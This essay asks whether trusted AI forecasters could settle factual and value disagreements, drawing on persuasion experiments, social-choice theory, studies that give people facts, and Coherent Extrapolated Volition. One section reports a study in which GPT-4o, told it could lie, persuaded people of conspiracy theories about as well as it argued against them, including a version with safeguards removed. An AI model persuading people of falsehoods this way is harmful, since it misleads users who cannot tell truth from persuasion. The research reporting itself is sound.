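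In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. This topic matters more to most people than the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the most popular topic in the original experiment. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among believers who talked with a chatbot and rose by about 1 point in a comparison group. After the conversation, 12% of the believers had crossed the midpoint of the scale into disbelief, compared with fewer than 1% in the comparison group.

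These experiments are encouraging because a few minutes of relevant facts shifted beliefs that many researchers had assumed people hold for psychological reasons that facts can't change. But experts almost universally reject those beliefs, so the chatbot had plenty of evidence to draw on. It would have far less for a dispute like the one about AI in 2100, where experts disagree and the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet.

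### Trusting a machine that makes mistakes

People who trust a predictor don't need to follow the evidence themselves. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to use application details to forecast, for example, how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether to base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

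*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found instead that people relied on the same advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, or how popular a song would become, and then received the advice. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between it and their own judgment. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered.

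The two results are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes, since the people in the second set of experiments hadn't seen any. Even the best possible predictor could lose people's trust this way. If it correctly gives ten independent events an 80% chance each, there is a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance that at least one won't happen, so people who abandon a forecaster after its first apparent mistake would probably abandon this one. In a later study, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. But if each person adjusts the forecast differently, it will no longer make them agree.

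Experiments that vary only whether people think they are talking to an AI or a person have had mixed results. Boissin and colleagues found no difference in how far participants changed their views when told they were talking to an AI or to an expert. Ballot and colleagues expected people to accept correction more easily from a machine, but believers changed their views nearly twice as much when they thought they were talking to a person. They also considered the supposed person more neutral. The second experiment excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have affected the comparison, although the excluded believers were similar in most respects to those who remained. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful about health, or may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study.

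Ballot and colleagues cite earlier studies in which strongly partisan Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were labeled as the work of an AI rather than a person. An AI might therefore reach some readers whom human fact-checkers can't. But the participants who talked about COVID-19 in 2026 saw the AI as the less neutral partner, so AI's reputation for impartiality may depend on the topic and may not last.

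### Choosing a forecaster

People who trust machines may still trust different ones. Final forecasts for the American Senate in November 2026 put the Democrats' chances anywhere from about 50% to 82%, and AI systems with different priors can also disagree when data are scarce. People can then quote whichever forecast suits them.

Having more good forecasts can widen a disagreement if each side quotes the one it prefers. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and five equally good, unbiased systems estimate that chance with independent errors of about 10 percentage points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 62% and the lowest about 38%. With twenty such systems, the average gap between the highest and lowest grows to about 37 points.

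Averaging would solve much of this problem, because the average of five such estimates has a typical error of only about 4.5 points. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's. But people who have already seen the forecasts may object to an average that doesn't favour them, so they would do better to agree on a system, or a way of combining several, before any system gives a forecast. Real systems may also differ less than these five, because they often share sources and therefore mistakes.

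### Agreement without truth

An AI system can also persuade people to agree, whether or not it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, the debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the position they were defending, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

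The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. A debater typically took 90 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters with about eight hours of coaching on how to beat it. Outside politics, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

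A policy position isn't true or false in the way a forecast is, so this experiment can't show whether AI is as good at persuading people of falsehoods as of truths. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then instructed an AI system to argue for or against it, with permission to lie. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

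| AI system | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points |

In the first two rows, the AI was about equally persuasive in either direction, so the fact that it had convinced someone was almost no evidence of whether the theory was true. People could not have relied on their impressions of the AI either, because they rated it as more informative, rated its arguments as stronger, and came away trusting AI more when it argued for the theory. The one difference in favour of the truth was that, with the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued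 for one.

The last row suggests a partial remedy. With a single instruction to be accurate, the AI changed people's beliefs more than twice as much when it argued against a conspiracy theory as when it argued for one. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. But these safeguards depend on whoever runs the system, and users can't see its instructions. If everyone consulted the same system with the wrong instructions, they could all agree on something false.

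After the version without safeguards had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues used a second conversation to correct its false claims. Belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. They could do this because they knew which conversation had been misleading, but with a forecast about the end of the century, nobody would know which conversation to correct.

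## Disagreement about what to want

Suppose that everyone trusted one honest forecaster and accepted every probability it gave. They would still have to decide what to do. The usual rule for choosing under uncertainty, called expected utility, is to multiply the probability of each possible outcome o of an action a by how much that outcome is worth, and then add up the results:

value of a = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

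A forecaster can supply the probabilities, P. The values, u, have to come from the people who are choosing.

Two members of a town council are deciding whether to evacuate the town before a possible flood. Both count an evacuation as a loss of 1. The first counts being caught by the flood as a loss of 10, and the second as a loss of 50. Evacuating is worthwhile when the probability of a flood multiplied by that loss is more than 1, so the first would evacuate at any risk above 10% and the second at any risk above 2%. If both accept a forecast of 5%, they will still disagree about whether to evacuate.

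If the forecaster could say for certain whether the river would flood, these two would agree every time, because they would no longer need to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one disaster. But certainty wouldn't end a disagreement about preferences like the one over the oak, where one neighbour cares more about the garage and the other about the shade.

### Three people who agree on every fact

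Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing whether to use a plot of land for a park, a school or housing. They agree about exactly what each would cost and what effects it would have, but they rank the options differently.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | School | Housing |
| Ben | School | Housing | Park |
| Cara | Housing | Park | School |

Ann and Cara prefer the park to the school, so the park beats the school by two votes to one. The school beats housing and housing beats the park by the same margin. Whichever option the three choose, two of them would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If each of the six possible rankings is equally likely for each person, a cycle appears in only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%.

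When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the group first chooses between the park and the school, and then between the winner and housing, the park wins the first vote and housing wins the second. A forecaster could change the result by telling everyone how the second vote would go. Ann would see that supporting the park leads to housing, her last choice, so she would vote for the school, which would then win both votes. But a chair with the same forecasts could anticipate this and still get any of the three results by choosing the right order.

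In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, he set some modest conditions for any method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. No single person's preferences should always prevail. The group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The method should give a consistent ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings people start with. When there are at least three options, no method meets all these conditions.

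A group can avoid cycles by giving each person's first choice two points and her second choice one. Suppose three of five people rank the park first, the school second and housing third, while the other two rank the school first, housing second and the park third. The school wins with 7 points to the park's 6. If housing then becomes impossible, the park beats the school by three votes to two, although nobody has changed her mind about either.

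Cycles can't arise if everyone sees the options as lying along the same line. Suppose the choice is between a small, a medium and a large park, and each person likes a size less the further it is from her favourite. With three voters, the middle person's favourite then beats any other size. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, points out that the rankings in Condorcet's cycle don't fit this pattern, however the options are lined up. Each option is somebody's last choice, so whichever one goes in the middle, somebody prefers both ends to it.

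A system that understood people perfectly might also know how strongly each of them felt, which rankings leave out. It could add up the strengths and pick the option with the highest total. But this would satisfy only people who think strength of feeling should decide the matter and who agree on how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

### When a forecast ends an agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can often agree on general rules because they can't tell how the rules will affect them personally. Someone choosing a tax system that will last for decades doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor, so she has a selfish reason to choose one that works well for people in most positions. Economists call this ignorance the veil of uncertainty. An accurate enough forecast would remove it, much as Hirshleifer's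 perfect forecast of the harvest destroyed the farmers' insurance.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform, knowing how many of them will gain and lose but not who. Each person votes for the reform if she expects to gain from it on average. A forecaster then names the winners and losers, and everyone votes again.

| | 40 people gain 2 and 60 lose 1 | 60 people gain 1 and 40 lose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain each person expects | +0.2 | −0.2 |
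| Vote before the forecast | 100 to 0 in favour | 100 to 0 against |
| Vote after the forecast | 60 to 40 against | 60 to 40 in favour |

The forecast divides people who had all agreed, and it reverses both decisions. Judged by the total, both decisions are also worse, because the group gives up a reform that would have gained 20 units overall and adopts one that loses 20.

Payments could fix this. In the first case, each of the 40 winners could pay 1.65, enough to give each loser 1.1, and everyone would be better off. In the second, the 40 losers could pay the winners 1.1 each to drop the reform. Such deals are hard to arrange, partly because people have a reason to exaggerate what they would lose. A predictor that revealed everyone's true losses would remove that obstacle, although it would also have caused the conflict.

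Forecasts can also help a good reform pass. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example in which 40 of every 100 people work in an industry that the reform is certain to help. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose, but nobody knows which. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2. The 60 expect to lose about 0.07 each on average, so they vote the reform down, even though 60 of every 100 people would have gained from it. If a forecaster identified the 20 who would gain, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

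Fernandez and Rodrik also construct the opposite case, in which everyone supports a reform that turns out to hurt 70 people in 100. People can correct this mistake, because once the reform is adopted they discover who has lost and can repeal it. If they reject a good reform, however, they never find out who would have gained. Uncertainty about who will gain or lose therefore favours leaving things as they are, even when nobody dislikes risk. A trusted forecaster would remove this bias by telling people in advance who the winners and losers would be.

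Fernandez and Rodrik think the bias may help explain the history of trade reform in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Businesses there opposed opening the economy to foreign trade, but became the policy's strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed it. In a comment on their paper, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), Antonio Ciccone suggests that support might also grow because people move into the activities a reform rewards and then want to keep the reform.

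Suppose a worker earns 10, and a reform will cut this to 8 unless she spends 3 on retraining for a job that pays 12. Retraining would leave her with 9, which is better than 8 but worse than the 10 she has now, so she votes against the reform. If it passes anyway and she retrains, repeal would cut her pay from 12 to 10, so she votes to keep it. She is right about the facts both times, so a perfect forecaster could predict both votes without giving her a reason to change either.

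### How far experts disagree about facts

These examples assume that everyone accepts the same facts. In real policy debates people disagree about both facts and values, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a disagreement. In 1996, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba tried to separate the two by surveying 134 specialists in labour and public economics at leading American universities (*Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, 1998). The economists rated policies in their own field and estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose by 10%. They also answered four questions about their values, including how they weighed efficiency against equity.

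At least three-quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of 13 proposals, a higher gasoline tax. Their policy views correlated more strongly with their answers about values than with their estimates of economic quantities. In labour economics, the typical correlation was 0.53 for values and 0.18 for estimates. In public economics, it was 0.35 for values and 0.13 for estimates.

The pattern varied a lot between policies. For some of them, the table shows how much of the variation in support a statistical model could explain from values alone and how much from the relevant estimates alone.

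| Proposal | Explained by values | Explained by factual estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 2.5% |
| End a job training programme | 35% | 12% |
| End affirmative action | 28% | 20% |
| Expand tax-free retirement accounts | 19% | 18% |
| Fund schools from state rather than local taxes | 11% | 24% |

Economists' estimates of how many jobs a minimum wage increase would eliminate barely predicted whether they supported it. On school funding, however, their estimates of its effect on test scores predicted their positions better than their values did.

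Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that economists may have understood the factual questions differently, which would weaken any link between their estimates and their policy views. But these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Random error in the estimates multiplies their correlation with policy views by the square root of the share of variation in the estimates that isn't error. To reduce a true correlation of 0.53 to 0.18, error would have to make up about 88% of that variation.

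A more serious problem is that the questions about values may have measured factual beliefs too. One question asked about redistributing income, which an economist might oppose because she thinks it wastes a lot of money, rather than because she cares little about equality. When the economists had to assume, in another question, that redistribution involved no loss of efficiency, their support rose by about 12 points out of 100 in labour economics and 16 in public economics. So the survey probably overstates how much they would still disagree if they all accepted the same facts, though it is hard to say by how much.

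### What happens when people learn the facts

Experiments can test the effect of facts more directly by giving information to some people and not to others. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, ran an online survey of about 4,000 Americans and showed half of them information about inequality and taxes. Some of it concerned their own position, such as what their household would be earning if incomes had grown equally since 1980.

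| View | Share who held it without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | +5 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | +3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | +36 points |

The information made people much more worried about inequality, but most of their policy views barely changed. On average they wanted the richest 1% to pay about 30% of their income in tax, and the information raised that average by less than one percentage point. Support for food stamps did not increase significantly.

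The estate tax was the exception because most people had greatly overestimated how many estates paid it. Very few are large enough to owe it. The presentation also helped, since a drier version of the same facts increased support only about half as much. Among the 145 people who answered again a month later, 20 points of the initial 34-point increase in support remained.

Kuziemko and colleagues found evidence that people held the other policy views because they didn't trust the government to carry out the policies, rather than because of values that facts can't change. Almost nine in ten agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. In a later experiment, asking people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout lowered their trust in government and their support for most programmes to reduce poverty. Someone who wants less inequality but expects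 the government to waste the money disagrees with the policy's supporters about a fact, so a trusted forecast of where the money would go might change her mind. In another experiment, people who saw what existing programmes provide to poor families became more supportive of most of them.

Facts about immigration have had even less effect. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years in which correcting Americans' large overestimates of the immigrant population did little to change their views on immigration. Sides writes on the political science site Good Authority that in an earlier study the average guess was 28% of the population, when the true figure was 12%. In one of the seven experiments, people who saw the correct number lowered their estimates by 6 percentage points, and those the researchers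 explicitly corrected lowered them by 11. Neither group became more favourable to immigration.

In their 2016 draft of the paper, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin report inconsistent results. On a five-point scale of support for reducing immigration, a correction in 2006 raised the average by 0.24, while a statement of the true figure in 2008 lowered it by 0.29. Two larger experiments in 2010 showed no clear effect when combined. Telling people about the immigrant population of their own area also made no difference. The researchers suggest that people's attitudes may cause the mistaken numbers, rather than result from them. Someone who already dislikes immigration may guess a high figure because it fits that view.

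These experiments corrected people's beliefs about the size of the immigrant population, which may matter little to their reasons for their views on immigration. A person who objects to immigration because she thinks it lowers wages learns nothing about wages from that number. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, tested a fact closer to a common complaint by telling Americans how much Mexican immigrants use welfare. The effect was again small. In their subtitle, they attribute it to "motivated reasoning and shifting goalposts", which suggests that people who lose one argument for their view may turn to another.

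Other facts have changed people's views. An earlier version of Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave's paper cites a notable exception from 2020. The economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth told Americans about research that found no harm to local wages from a large wave of immigration, and support for admitting more low-skilled workers rose. Good Authority describes a study in which a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and how they learn the language, increased support for immigration. *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (Dolan, 2020) reports a similar result that lasted at least a month.

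Information therefore seems to change a preference mainly when it corrects a belief that the preference depends on. A perfect predictor could find those beliefs far more reliably than researchers who have to guess which facts matter to people. The experiments so far may understate how much it could change preferences, especially since most gave people a few facts in a single sitting.

### Choices with no facts in dispute

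Researchers can also remove factual disagreement by telling people exactly what each choice will cause. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Players see who will die if the car continues and who will die if it swerves, then choose what the car does. The game collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

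Players in most places preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, China and Saudi Arabia than in a group of mostly Latin American countries. Players from more individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. Players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

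No forecast could have settled these differences, because the players already knew what would happen. However, the players were volunteers, many of them young men, and their choices had no consequences. The players may also have guessed at missing facts, such as how many years an old man had left. The results are good evidence that people weigh the same deaths differently, but less reliable evidence of how much countries differ. They also show a good deal of agreement, since countries usually differed in the strength of a preference, not its direction.

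### Whether full knowledge would change what people want

Everyone in these studies still knew very little compared with a perfect predictor. Perhaps people who knew everything would want the same things.

David Hume gave the classic reason to doubt that perfect prediction would end disagreement about what to want. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that factual beliefs can't move anyone to act unless she also wants something. If a woman wants a fruit because she thinks it is sweet, learning that it is sour will end her desire for it. But her liking for sweet things is not a belief, so no fact can prove it false. Learning more can change what she wants as a means to something else without changing her most basic desires.

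Hume's argument doesn't show how many disagreements are of the basic kind. People who disagree about eating octopuses may really disagree about whether octopuses suffer. Many religious people oppose assisted suicide because of what they believe God wants, and they might change their minds if they stopped believing it. Full knowledge could end many disputes that look like clashes of values. But it wouldn't end the conflict between two mothers who each want the only available kidney for her own child. They could know everything about both children, and even agree that a coin toss is fairest, and each would still hope to win the toss.

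Some philosophers have used full knowledge to define what is right or good. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal interest in the result, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two ideal observers might react differently to the same act. If their characters or upbringing had given them different attitudes, the definition would not guarantee that knowledge removed the difference.

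Brandt later argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a person's desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. A fear of dogs that came from one bad experience might disappear this way, while a love of music would probably remain. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to have clear liquids instead.

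Neither theory requires different people's informed selves to want the same things. Lonnie's informed self wants what is good for Lonnie, and another traveller's informed self may want that traveller to have the last bottle of water.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether the idea of being fully informed makes sense even for one person. Sobel argued that properly comparing two lives requires knowing what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing about other lives. A person who remembers years of travel and parties can't experience life in an isolated religious community the way someone who has never left it does. If she tries the lives one after another, each may change how she reacts to the next. If she forgets each life before starting another, she has to compare them from memories that she recovers all at once, and the shock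 could make her judgment unreliable. Rosati added that someone who had absorbed every possible point of view might be so different from the original person that her opinion would have no special authority.

A perfect predictor could avoid some of these difficulties because it could calculate what a person would want after each kind of experience without putting her through it. But the calculation might have several correct answers, depending on the order of the experiences. For example, a woman might prefer the religious community if she learned about it first, and city life if she learned about that first. Both predictions would be true, but she couldn't use them to determine which order leads to the preference she should trust.

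### A plan for wishes that may not agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea of informed wishes to all of humanity. He proposed giving a superintelligent AI the goal of working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't give him what he wants.

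Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky names three ways they can go wrong. A person's informed wishes have "spread" when they are unpredictable, perhaps because they depend on chance events in his life. They have "muddle" when they contradict each other, as when someone would be equally unhappy with or without a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain an informed wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the truth about the boxes at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other informed wishes, and might never understand the most distant ones.

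In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act only where people's informed wishes agreed strongly enough. The strength and clarity of those wishes would count as well as the number of people who share them, so a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might not outweigh a strong and clear one among 10%. This requires some way to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which Arrow's theorem leaves out. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Where humanity's future wishes depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open. If the wishes were too chaotic to work out, it should stop safely instead of guessing.

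LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge as one of the proposal's main problems, and notes that Yudkowsky considered his essay on it obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. The plan allows for a failure to converge, but such a failure would limit what it could achieve. If people, once informed, agreed only that humanity should survive and that nobody should suffer pointlessly, the AI could contribute little to an argument about taxes or immigration.

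Yudkowsky also warns people not to use the idea on each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes better than Fred does. His reasons are that people are bad at this kind of prediction and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent machine. A perfect predictor would remove the first reason, because what it told Fred about his informed wishes would be true. Fred would be glad to hear about the diamond, but if he heard that ten years of study would end his faith, he might decide not to study.
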